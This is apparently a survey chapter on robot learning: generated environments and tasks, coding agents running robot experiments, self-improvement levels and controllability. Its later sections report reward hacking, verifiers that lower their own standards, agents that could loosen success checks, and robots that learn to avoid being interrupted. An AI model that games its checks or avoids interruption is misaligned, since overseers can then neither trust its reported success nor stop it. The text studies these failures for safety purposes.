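Competition makes a robot's task harder without a new score, but the arena stays as people built it. A program can also change the arena or the task itself. FIND did this in a limited way by choosing what to practise from eight tasks that people had written. Other methods create new tasks, which must be neither too easy nor too hard for the robot to learn from.

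### POET: evolving obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker that moves in two dimensions. A short list of numbers sets each course's features, including the range of gap widths, the range of stump heights and the roughness of the ground. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and for using its motors, and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

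POET starts with flat ground and one random controller, then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutate.** The program picks courses on which the current controller scores at least 200, and makes copies with slightly different numbers.
2. **Filter.** It tries the parent course's controller on each copy and discards the copy unless the score is between 50 and 300. Courses unlike the existing ones get priority.
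3. **Train.** Every course has its own controller, which the OpenAI-ES evolution strategy improves.
4. **Transfer.** From time to time, the program tests controllers on one another's courses. If a visiting controller does better than the resident one, it takes over.

Suppose a controller scores 220 on its own course, and 20, 140 and 310 on three altered copies. The method keeps only the second copy, because the first is too hard for the controller and the third is too easy. When there are more than 20 courses, the method removes the oldest.

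Transfer from a harder course can improve performance on an easier one. In one run, a controller on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. Its descendant on a course with small stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this controller back to the flat course, where it reached 349 points after further training. The crouching controller reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

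The researchers took some of the hardest courses that POET had solved and trained new controllers directly on them, five times each. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. The researchers also trained controllers on a series of gradually harder courses leading up to each target course, with the same amount of training as POET had used. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty levels but not for the other two. POET without transfer solved no courses at the hardest level.

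These results from 2019 show that training directly on a hard task can fail where an indirect approach works. But every target was a course that POET had already solved, so the comparison couldn't reveal courses that direct training can solve and POET can't. Wang, Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Each run also took about ten days on 256 processor cores. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up, concedes that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

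### PAIRED: using a helper to measure difficulty

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, criticised POET for relying on a threshold that people choose by hand. Their method, PAIRED, measures difficulty by comparing two agents. One is the learner that the designer wants to train, and the other is a helper that practises in the same environments. A third network, the adversary, builds the environments. Its reward is the regret:

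regret = helper's return − learner's return

The table uses invented returns for four mazes to show why this matters. A plain adversary has no helper and gets more reward when the learner does worse.

| Maze | Learner's return | Helper's return | Plain adversary's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long maze | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
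| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain adversary gets the same reward for the long maze and the walled-in goal. Only the walled-in goal keeps giving that reward however much the learner improves, so this adversary tends towards impossible mazes. An adversary rewarded for regret gets nothing for the impossible maze, because the helper fails there too, and gets the most for the short maze. Once the learner matches the helper's score of 0.8 on the short maze, the regret there falls to zero and the long maze becomes the best choice. The mazes therefore get harder as the learner improves, without a difficulty threshold.

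Regret depends on the helper's skill, though. If the helper hasn't yet learned to solve a difficult maze, the adversary gets no more reward for that maze than for an impossible one.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after training with a plain adversary and none after training on random mazes. In another, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. In a separate experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers let the plain adversary use its full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

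The benchmark *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026) compares several such methods on four-legged robots. ACCEL, which mutates environments and favours those with high regret, scored 5 to 49% higher than an ordinary terrain curriculum on four measures and about the same on a fifth. PAIRED also beat the ordinary curriculum on the first four. But a version of PLR, which replays earlier environments with high estimated regret, did worse than a random mix of terrains.

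### Setting a goal by reaching it first

Another way to avoid impossible tasks is to have one robot complete each task before another attempts it. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) used two policies, Alice and Bob, that control identical simulated robot arms. Alice moves objects around on a table for a fixed number of steps. Bob then starts from the original arrangement and has to reproduce Alice's final one. Bob's task always has at least one solution, because Alice has just carried it out.

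Bob earns one point for each object in the right place, and five more when all of them are in place. For a valid goal, Alice earns six points if Bob fails and one if Bob succeeds, so Alice learns to set goals that Bob can't yet reach. Alice loses three points for leaving objects outside a permitted area.

When Bob fails, the algorithm also trains it to imitate Alice's movements. Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks without practising directly on these test tasks, but failed completely on all four when the imitation was removed. The researchers spent considerable time designing curricula by hand for comparison, but even the best one didn't teach the robot to pick up or stack blocks. A larger version, trained with up to ten objects of many shapes, could also set a table and solve simple puzzles, though it still had trouble with rolling balls and tall stacks.

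Bob has to start from exactly the same arrangement as Alice, which is easy in a simulator. On a physical robot, somebody or something would have to restore the table before each of Bob's turns. Plappert and colleagues therefore trained only in simulation and left transfer to real robots for future work.

### Language models that write the terrain

POET could only vary a few numbers that describe a course, whereas a language model can write a whole program that builds one. *Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write programs that generate terrain for robot parkour, much as Eureka used GPT-4 to write rewards. Each program returns a map of ground heights and the positions of eight goals.

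In every round, eight policies train separately, each on its own set of terrains. The system then tests all eight on every terrain generated so far. The best policy is usually the starting point for the next round, and GPT-4o writes variations on the terrains that policy trained on. The prompt includes the policy's success rate and the parts of its reward, so that GPT-4o can adjust the difficulty. Five rounds took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors and cost about $15 in GPT-4o fees.

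The researchers tested the final policies on 20 simulated courses that GPT-4o had never seen. On average, Eurekaverse's policies reached nearly two more goals than policies trained on terrain designed by people, and almost matched policies trained on the test courses. When the researchers always asked for harder terrain without telling GPT-4o how the policy was doing, performance rose at first and then declined. Training only on the terrains from the last round also worked poorly, because they were too hard for a policy starting from scratch.

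Liang and colleagues also ran the policies on a real four-legged robot, the 12 kg Unitree Go1. It jumped gaps of up to 75 cm, climbed boxes more than 50 cm high and walked up a 30-degree ramp. The policy trained on human-designed terrain generally did worse, and it damaged the robot on the ramp, so they stopped that test early. It may have done worse partly because its terrain came from an earlier project whose robot had stronger motors. Still, the tests show that skills learned on generated terrain can work outside the simulator. None of the experiments with POET, PAIRED or asymmetric self-play had tested this.

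### RoboGen: writing the task as well

Eurekaverse varies the terrain, but the task is always parkour. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *RoboGen*, also had a language model decide what the robot should learn. Their system works in a cycle of proposing a task, generating a scene for it and learning the skill:

1. **Propose.** The program gives GPT-4 a robot and an object from a list. For a microwave, GPT-4 might suggest heating a bowl of soup.
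2. **Generate.** GPT-4 names the other objects the scene needs, and the program looks them up in a database of more than 800,000 models. A vision-language model rejects unsuitable ones. GPT-4 then sets the objects' sizes and positions, and makes sure, for example, that a door the robot should open starts closed.
3. **Learn.** GPT-4 splits the task into steps and chooses a method for each one. It writes a reward function if the method is reinforcement learning. The robot then trains in simulation.

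On 69 of the generated tasks, an average of 77% of training runs produced the intended skill. Success depended heavily on the choice of methods. The robot failed at most of 12 tasks involving objects with moving parts when it could use only reinforcement learning, without the routines for reaching and grasping that people had programmed.

People also inspected 155 generated tasks and found 13 faulty scenes and six faulty rewards or task breakdowns. One scene asked the robot to load paper into a printer whose tray couldn't move. One reward for folding a chair encouraged the robot to unfold it, because GPT-4 had misread which joint angle meant "folded". Wang, Xian and colleagues say that checking the learned skills on a large scale is an unsolved problem, and they didn't test the skills on a physical robot.

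### Choosing tasks that are worth learning

A task can be the right difficulty and still be pointless. A robot could spend years learning to kick a ball into goals at slightly different positions, and each position would count as a new, learnable task. Researchers often choose tasks by learning progress, or how quickly the robot's success rate is changing, but this doesn't exclude such trivial variations. *OMNI* (2023) also uses a language model to pick out interesting tasks, on the theory that a model trained on human writing reflects what people find worthwhile. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

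*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) combined this filter with generated code. A language model receives similar tasks that the robot has already learned or failed, proposes a new one, and writes its environment, reward and a separate check for success. Given a second prompt, a language model compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. If the robot fails, the model can make the task easier. For example, after a simulated robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing.

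In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the filter rejected one. But when 50 people judged the robot's attempts, they agreed with the generated success checks only 72.7% of the time, so some of the 16 may not be real successes.

With the filter, the system produced a wider variety of tasks over 200 rounds, although in this experiment the researchers assumed that the robot learned every task. In runs with real training, the system also created and solved more new tasks that a language model judged interesting. But this measure favours a system that uses the same kind of judgement to choose its tasks.

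### Does this remove the designer?

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) ranks generating new tasks and experience as the most autonomous of four ways for a robot to improve itself. But each of these systems still works within limits that people set.

| System | What it generates | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Size of the obstacles and roughness of the ground | Types of obstacle, maximum sizes, score thresholds, body, reward |
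| PAIRED | Positions of walls, start and goal | The maze world and its reward |
| Asymmetric self-play | Arrangements of objects | Objects, permitted area, accuracy required, rewards |
| Eurekaverse | Terrain | Reward, simulator, an example program, limits on height |
| RoboGen | Tasks, scenes and rewards | Objects and example tasks, learning methods, simulator |
| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks, environments, rewards and success checks | Three starting tasks, robot, simulator |

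These limits can determine what a robot is able to learn. POET's courses stop getting harder once the gaps and stumps reach their maximum size. Faldor and colleagues say their simulator restricts which tasks the system can create, and suggest letting a future version modify simulators or write new ones. That would remove one limit but make the system harder to control.

But people make these choices once, and the system then reuses them for thousands of tasks. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for language models in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They argue that human goals, tools and environments remain essential, but that people can do less of the repeated work during learning. By that standard, POET and Eurekaverse did reduce human work. Nobody had to design another course while POET was running, and Eurekaverse produced five rounds of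 terrain from one set of instructions.

Designers usually have to repeat this setup for each type of problem. POET's threshold of 200 points only makes sense for its walker and reward, so a different robot would need new numbers. PAIRED avoids the need to choose a threshold by training a helper agent. To move Eurekaverse from parkour to kitchen work, a designer would have to write a new example, reward and checks for impossible scenes.

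The reply is also weaker for checking tasks than for designing them. If RoboGen's error rates stayed the same, 1,000 new tasks would include about 84 faulty scenes and 39 faulty rewards or task breakdowns that somebody would have to find. People would therefore have more checking to do as more tasks were generated, unless a reliable program could do it for them. OMNI-EPIC's success checks weren't reliable enough for that.

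People also still have to supply an independent evaluator. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy, its task generator and its evaluator can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stagnates or falls. In Eurekaverse, people provided an independent evaluator by designing the 20 test courses and keeping them out of GPT-4o's prompts.

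## Coding agents that run the robot experiments

A robot can practise for days with a training procedure that doesn't suit it. FIND chose its own tasks but couldn't replace its learning algorithm with a better one. Normally a person has to notice the problem, edit the code, start another run and compare the results. Coding agents can now do much of this work. They can write training code, launch trials, read the logs and keep the changes that help. Eureka improved reward functions this way in simulation. Newer systems let agents revise almost any part of the training, and some run the experiments on physical robots.

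### ENPIRE: making practice automatic first

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave coding agents a fleet of eight robot stations. Each station has two small arms, cameras, a workstation and its own agent. There were four tasks:

- **Push-T:** push a T-shaped block into a target position without gripping it.
- **Pin insertion:** plug pins into holes 4 mm in diameter.
- **GPU insertion:** press a graphics card into a narrow slot on a motherboard.
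- **Zip-tie cutting:** pick up scissors and cut the tail off a zip tie.

In the first stage, people and agents together build what a robot needs to practise unattended. They start with safety limits on where and how the arms may move. If a robot crosses a limit, the trial counts as a failure and the robot resets. The gripper's force also has a cap, so a misaligned pin makes the robot stall instead of breaking something.

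People record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the success check must be. An agent then writes the program for it. To check whether a zip tie is fastened, the program looks for the strap passing through the head in two camera views, because a single view can be misleading. The pin check combines camera images with the depth of the pin and the force on the gripper.

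The agent couldn't train the zip-tie check on the labelled test recordings or change how the accuracy was calculated. But it could study the check's mistakes on those recordings, so the test wasn't fully independent.

The agents also write the reset programs. For GPU insertion, the program finds the card and the slot, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position, using motor torque to confirm the grip. Resets start the robot at the hardest part of the task. In pin insertion, a programmed routine picks up the pin and holds it over the hole, so the policy only has to learn the insertion.

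People review these programs and the agents correct them. The programs are then frozen, so agents can use them but not edit them. Otherwise, an agent told to maximise success could loosen the success check.

### Improving the policy without people

In the second stage, the agents try to raise the success rate by themselves. For pin insertion, the goal was 50 successes in a row. The agents could edit the training code, search the internet, start trials and inspect the recordings without needing approval for each command. They tried imitation, several forms of reinforcement learning and combinations of the two.

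Xiao and colleagues describe this stage as running without human intervention, but they thank five people for operating the fleet. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) documents the remaining human work more clearly. Its agent could ask an operator for help, and the study reports every reset and intervention in the agent's notes.

ENPIRE's agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. But the robot was allowed eight retries in each trial. If its nine chances were independent, a policy that succeeded only 40% of the time on each would still reach 99%:

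1 − 0.6⁹ = 0.99

Xiao and colleagues point out that the attempts aren't independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong. They also argue that a useful robot has to recover from mistakes. That is fair when a failed attempt does no harm, but the 99% doesn't measure how often the first attempt works, which matters if a failure can bend a pin or hold up a production line.

The target of 50 successes in a row is also less strict than it sounds. A policy that succeeds 97% of the time has a 22% chance of meeting it in any one series of 50 trials, so an agent that keeps testing such policies will probably meet it before long.

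### Where the agents failed

Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents on Push-T: Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. The agents improved a program of control rules instead of training a neural network. All three solved the task in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long.

Two of the three failed on the real robot. Friction, the arm's response and the block's movement vary between real trials, so it is harder to tell whether a change to the program helped. In later tasks, the researchers encouraged agents to combine control rules with learned policies. Newer models may also do better.

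Better access to camera images didn't always help. On an easier version of Push-T, an agent that could look at images directly finished first. An agent that couldn't look at images but could write code to extract information from them came second, ahead of one that had to call a separate program to describe them. The logs apparently contained enough information to work from, while the repeated calls took time.

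### Selecting recipes across the fleet

When several agents work on one task, each starts from the same training code and tries its own ideas. The agents share their code through Git, which records every version of a program. They can copy a successful recipe, merge it with their own or abandon an idea that isn't working.

ENPIRE works much like evolution, with training recipes in place of genomes and success rates in place of fitness. Its agents exchange the code that trains the policy, rather than connection strengths as Watson and colleagues' light-seeking robots did. But an agent chooses each change after reading logs and research papers, instead of mutating recipes at random, and no fixed rule determines which recipes are kept.

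In one pin-insertion run, the agents recorded at least 76 ideas, and a few of them produced most of the improvement in success rate. The best was a penalty for movements that differed too much from those in the training examples, which raised the average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Adjusting the amount of data used in each update added only 0.9 points.

More robots shortened the search but used more robot time in total.

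| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Total robot time with eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | More than 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | 5.3 hours |

The speed-up alone doesn't show that sharing recipes helped, since eight agents working separately would also have more chances to find a good recipe early. Sharing also had a drawback, because as the fleet grew, agents spent more time summarising one another's work and each robot stood idle for longer.

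Token use, the amount of text the language models process, grew faster than the fleet. Tokens used per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. The total number of tokens needed for a successful policy also increased much faster than the time needed fell.

A laboratory with several tasks may therefore finish sooner by giving each robot its own task. Eight robots working separately could finish eight tasks like Push-T in about five hours, but they would need 16 hours if they worked together on one task at a time.

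### Practising in a copy of the real task

Practice on hardware wears out robots and needs a reset program for each task. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the practice into a simulator, using one human demonstration per task. A coding agent builds a simulated copy of the scene from the start of the recorded demonstration, and the final state defines success.

A program then replays the recorded arm movements in the copy. If the real gripper picked up an apple but the simulated one misses it, something in the copy is probably wrong. A person confirms the success criterion once.

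Another agent improves the robot's control program in rounds. It runs the program on practice layouts, finds the first step that went wrong and revises it. The system keeps the new version only if it succeeds more often on a separate set of layouts. On a drawer task, the final program succeeded 98% of the time with this rule, while without it the success rate was still 0% after eight rounds.

Across eight tasks in simulation, programs that an agent wrote in a single attempt succeeded 27% of the time, while the final programs succeeded 97% of the time. Three other robots practised in the same simulated scenes without new demonstrations. On physical robots, the programs succeeded in 223 of 280 trials, or 80%. A humanoid succeeded in only 13 of 40 trials because its base shifted whenever its arms moved. Practice used about 30 million tokens for each task on each robot.

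In the newspaper report *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*, 张 (2026) writes that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a similar cycle in Graph-as-Policy. Agents connect separate skills, such as finding an object and planning a grasp, into a control program and test it in simulation. For a task that involved wiping ink off a metal rod, OpenAI's Astra model took less than an hour to build a working simulation from a video of a real robot. When the real robot knocked the rod over, the researchers gave Astra a video of the failure, and it revised both the simulation and the program.

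Ambi Robotics has used the Berkeley method to update its parcel-sorting robots. 张 reports that in tests each robot sorted over 15,000 more parcels per year, and says the updates now run on about 30% of the company's US fleet.

*Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needs no human demonstrations of the task. It builds an environment, generates data there, trains a policy and repeats these steps until the policy works on a real robot. A language model could instead steer the robot directly, but *Robot-Use Agents* notes that this causes long delays between commands and may be less reliable than established robot software. Cléo's agent does its slow reasoning during development, and a fast policy then controls the robot.

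### Six levels of self-improvement

These systems automate different parts of learning. Zhou and colleagues classify them on a scale from L0 to L5, according to what changes and how widely the change helps. A capability update changes something the robot uses while doing a task, such as its policy or a library of skills. A procedure update changes part of the learning process, such as the training code or the rule for accepting a new policy.

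| | Gain on the same task | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability update** | L1 | L3 |
| **Procedure update** | L2 | L4 |

Two tasks count as the same if they need the same skills in the same order. For example, taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, but taking one from inside a closed cabinet is a different task because the robot must also open the door.

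Ordinary training can change parts of the learning system without counting as a procedure update. MEDAL++, for example, keeps retraining the classifier that supplies its reward, but the training method stays fixed.

The rules give these levels for three systems:

| System | What changes | Where the gain appears | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | The policy, with help from human takeovers | The same task | L0 |
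| ENPIRE, pin insertion | The training code | The same task | L2 |
| ASPIRE | A library of guidance for writing robot programs | Longer tasks with new combinations of skills | L3 |

HIL-SERL achieves excellent results but is at L0 because people intervene during learning. ASPIRE's agent builds its library while working on short simulated tasks and consults it when writing programs for longer ones. The library counts as a capability because the agent uses it to carry out a new task.

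ENPIRE's agents also wrote down what they learned from pin insertion, and these notes helped other agents reach a high success rate on GPU insertion. It is debatable whether this would raise ENPIRE's level, since both tasks mainly require grasping and inserting.

The levels apply to a chosen period of learning and don't measure total human work. ENPIRE can therefore reach L2 in its second stage even though people helped build the resets and success checks in the first.

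### Recursive gain

L5 requires L4 and evidence that the robot is getting better at improving, which Zhou and colleagues call recursive gain. To test for it, researchers give the old and new learning procedures the same starting robot, past experience and budget. An independent evaluator then scores the resulting robots on several tasks. Each new procedure must produce a better robot than the previous procedure did.

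Suppose a robot's average success rises from 50% to 60% in the first round of learning. The system then revises its procedure, and success rises to 66% in the second round. The second gain is smaller, but the revision may still have helped. It helped if the old procedure would have reached only 63% in the second round, but made no difference if the old procedure would also have reached 66%. We can't tell which is true from the rising scores alone.

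The comparison takes a lot of time on physical robots. If five tasks each took five hours of practice, as Push-T did with one robot, testing a single revision with ten runs of each procedure would take 500 robot-hours.

Zhou and colleagues surveyed the field and found no system that meets L5. Sun and colleagues already use the term "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, for agents that repeatedly revise a robot's control code. RESET's rules for practising and accepting changes stay fixed, so its improvement on each task would be L1 on the L0–L5 scale.

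### Why a changing verifier needs an outside test

The verifier is the part of the learning procedure that decides which changes to keep. It can judge a new training method by using it to train robots and then testing them. But if the verifier also judges changes to itself, it can accept changes that lower its standard.

Suppose a verifier accepts any new policy that succeeds in at least eight of ten trials, and the system lowers the threshold to six. More policies will pass, but the robot may get worse. Zhou and colleagues therefore want the independent evaluator, which the system can't change, to compare the robots that result from the old and new verifiers.

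In one of Sun and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to place a carton upright on a box. A program that knocked the carton flat had a 100% success rate under the loosely worded criterion "carton on box", but 0% under the criterion from the demonstration, which required the carton to be upright. A system that could choose its own criterion might have kept the loose one and reported perfect success.

RESET and ENPIRE avoid this problem by freezing their success checks before practice begins. Freezing a check also preserves any mistake in it, so people need to review the check first. In RESET, this review changed the criterion for only one of the eight tasks, the carton task.

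An independent evaluator can also become less reliable if the system uses its results too often. If a system tests 20 policies in 50 trials each, and every policy has a true success rate of 80%, the highest score will be about 90% by luck. Zhou and colleagues recommend limiting how much the system learns from the evaluator, and using fresh tests or a statistical correction for the final result.

RESET used its final 50 layouts per task only once, after development had ended. But these layouts used the same simulated scene as practice, so they couldn't reveal an error in the scene. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately made the simulated table 2 cm too low. A cup-stacking program succeeded in 98% of practice trials, so the agent found nothing to fix. After practice, the programs succeeded only 18 to 20% of the time in the correct scene.

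Sun and colleagues checked the simulator against real robots by recreating the object positions from each real trial and running the same program in simulation. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials on the robot that had supplied the demonstrations, and in 90% of trials on a second robot that was not used to build the scenes.

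## Controllability: getting and correcting the intended behaviour

Controlling a learning robot means getting it to learn the behaviour that people intended and being able to change or stop it later. Carbot could learn to circle the lamp without ever reaching it, although anyone could still stop it by picking it up. Another robot might learn its task well but also learn to avoid the places where people tend to stop it.

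### High scores for the wrong behaviour

In the RESET experiment, a program that knocked a carton flat got a perfect score under a loosely worded criterion. This kind of reward hacking is familiar enough in evolutionary computing that researchers have collected examples. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, chosen from 90 submissions.

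Karl Sims had trouble evolving creatures that walk. He measured fitness as average speed over ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which somersaulted to get further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. The first fitness function measured the highest point a creature's centre of gravity reached, so some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored creatures by how far their initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some scores went up almost tenfold, but these creatures weren't jumping either. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they fell head first while the foot of the pole swung up.

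Flaws in a simulator can have the same effect as flaws in the score. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Small bodies could sink into the ground between steps, and the simulator then pushed them back up. Evolution therefore favoured robots with only a few cells, which used the energy from this error to vibrate across the ground.

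Disabling part of a robot doesn't reliably limit its behaviour either. In one experiment, researchers used MAP-Elites to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box, then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close. They expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. With some controllers, the arm instead hit the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers apart, then gripped the box and carried it around.

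The collection contains only striking cases, so it can't show how common reward hacking is. But Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended goal and the actual score is probably the most common way evolution surprises researchers. Published papers may understate the problem, since researchers often repair the score and report only the final version.

Learning the score from people doesn't prevent reward hacking. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. On video, this looked like a grasp to the people comparing clips. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

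### When success and the wrong behaviour rise together

These cases are easy to recognise once somebody watches the robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL, measured a less obvious failure in *CriticHack*. A robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained policies in simulation with Robometer, a model that scores camera images, and tested them on a real arm. For comparison, they trained other policies with the simulator's own measure of task completion. Each row of the table shows the results of 120 real trials.

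| Training reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with repair | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate but also nearly tripled the number of times the robot opened the wrong drawer. A designer who looked only at the success rate would have missed this. The difference in wrong-drawer openings from the policies trained on the simulator's measure was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The size of the effect on hardware is uncertain, but simulations with many more trials showed the same pattern.

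Robometer had also looked accurate before training. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Most of the failures were easy to tell from successes because the robot had achieved very little. But Robometer scored successes higher than attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point, the best policy changes the frequency of each possible attempt according to its score r:

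new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(r/β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. Before training in simulation, 17% of attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and 69% did neither. Their average scores were 0.64, 0.61 and about 0.18. Suppose every attempt got the average score of its group and β were 0.5. The formula then gives 30% successes, 23% wrong drawers and 47% other failures. The actual training runs ended with about 27% successes and 25% wrong drawers. Both outcomes became more common because both scored well above the overall average of 0.32, even though successes scored slightly higher.

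This suggests a check that designers can run before training. They let the starting policy attempt the task, label the results and compare the average scores. On the drawer task, a reward model is unsafe if attempts with the wrong drawer score above the overall average. The check correctly predicted the outcome of training in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

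The repair in the last row of the table works only in simulation. After each attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original place, re-renders the images and has Robometer score them, so opening the upper drawer earns no reward. Both the check and the repair still rely on the designer to anticipate the kind of mistake, which here is acting on the wrong object.

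### Which problems does evolution share?

In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) applies a well-known list of five accident problems to evolution. The list comes from research on machine learning in general, and its running example is a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | Example | What is different with evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot breaks a vase on its way to a mess | Little, but experiments usually take place in bare arenas with nothing to break |
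| Reward hacking | It makes new messes so that it can clean them up | Little |
| Costly supervision | Nobody has time to inspect the room after every trial | Each trial gets one score, so a person can't simply label a few of its steps |
| Safe exploration | It tries something harmful while learning | A random change to a safe controller may make it unsafe |
| Unfamiliar situations | It moves to a different kind of building | Researchers have often tested controllers only in the conditions of training |

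Evolution therefore shares all five problems. The biggest differences concern supervision and exploration. A reinforcement learner can use hard-to-obtain human judgments on a small part of its experience to learn which easily measured signals correlate with those judgments. Lehman says this may not transfer easily to evolution, and suggests training a separate model to predict fitness from the robot's sensor readings and movements. To make exploration safer, a designer can look for controllers that keep working after small random changes, since their offspring are more likely to be safe.

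Evolution may also help with the last problem. An algorithm such as POET could generate difficult tests for a controller, however it was trained. Lehman leaves open whether evolution also creates safety problems, particularly when it has no explicit objective.

### What the designer can adjust

Suppose Carbot reaches the lamp but scrapes along the walls on the way. The table shows how a designer could correct this with each method. In the last row, Carbot's opponents are the evolving controllers that move the lamp.

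| Method | Main adjustment | Correction | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward at each step | Subtract a point for each contact | Actions that lead to contact become less likely |
| Evolution | Selection and encoding | Subtract contacts from the total, or build in a turn away from walls | Controllers that scrape have fewer offspring, or can no longer scrape for long |
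| Co-evolution | Rules of the contest | The car loses if it touches a wall | The car avoids walls, but its opponents may start keeping the lamp close to them |

The designer could write the same penalty for all three methods, but its effect is most direct in reinforcement learning, less direct in evolution and least direct in co-evolution. Reinforcement learning can discourage one action and leave the rest of the behaviour mostly intact. Evolution keeps or discards whole controllers, so it may lose a good way of finding the lamp along with the scraping. In co-evolution, correcting one side also changes what works for the other.

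More direct adjustment doesn't always give better control. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid world, a bonus for progress applied at every step, and the agent learned to move back and forth to collect it. Changing the encoding can be the most dependable correction because it removes a behaviour from the search, but the designer has to know in advance which behaviour to exclude.

People can also choose which controllers become parents instead of writing a fitness function. Lehman thinks this could help with nearly all five accident problems, because human judgment then guides the search throughout. This is hard to scale because people soon tire of comparing controllers.

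### Stopping a robot that is still learning

Although a stop button is easy to install, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that it is hard to train a robot that doesn't learn to avoid being stopped.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because the outside work matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The person meant only to protect the robot from the rain, but the learning algorithm treated the interruptions as part of the task.

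They call a robot safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. It should learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. To make this possible, they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own actions. When the person presses the button, a fixed "interruption policy", such as standing still, takes over from the learned one.

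Whether the interruptions then affect learning depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the return from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the old value towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, whatever the robot does next, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes.

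In a simplified version of the warehouse, the robot starts at the door, where it can sort a box for 0.6 points, which ends the trial, or go outside for no immediate reward. Outside, it can carry in a box for 1 point or stand still for no points. A person forces it to stand still half the time, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Algorithm | Learned value of going outside | Choice at the door |
|---|---|---|
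| Q-learning | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45 | Sort boxes inside |
| Safe Sarsa | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Go outside |

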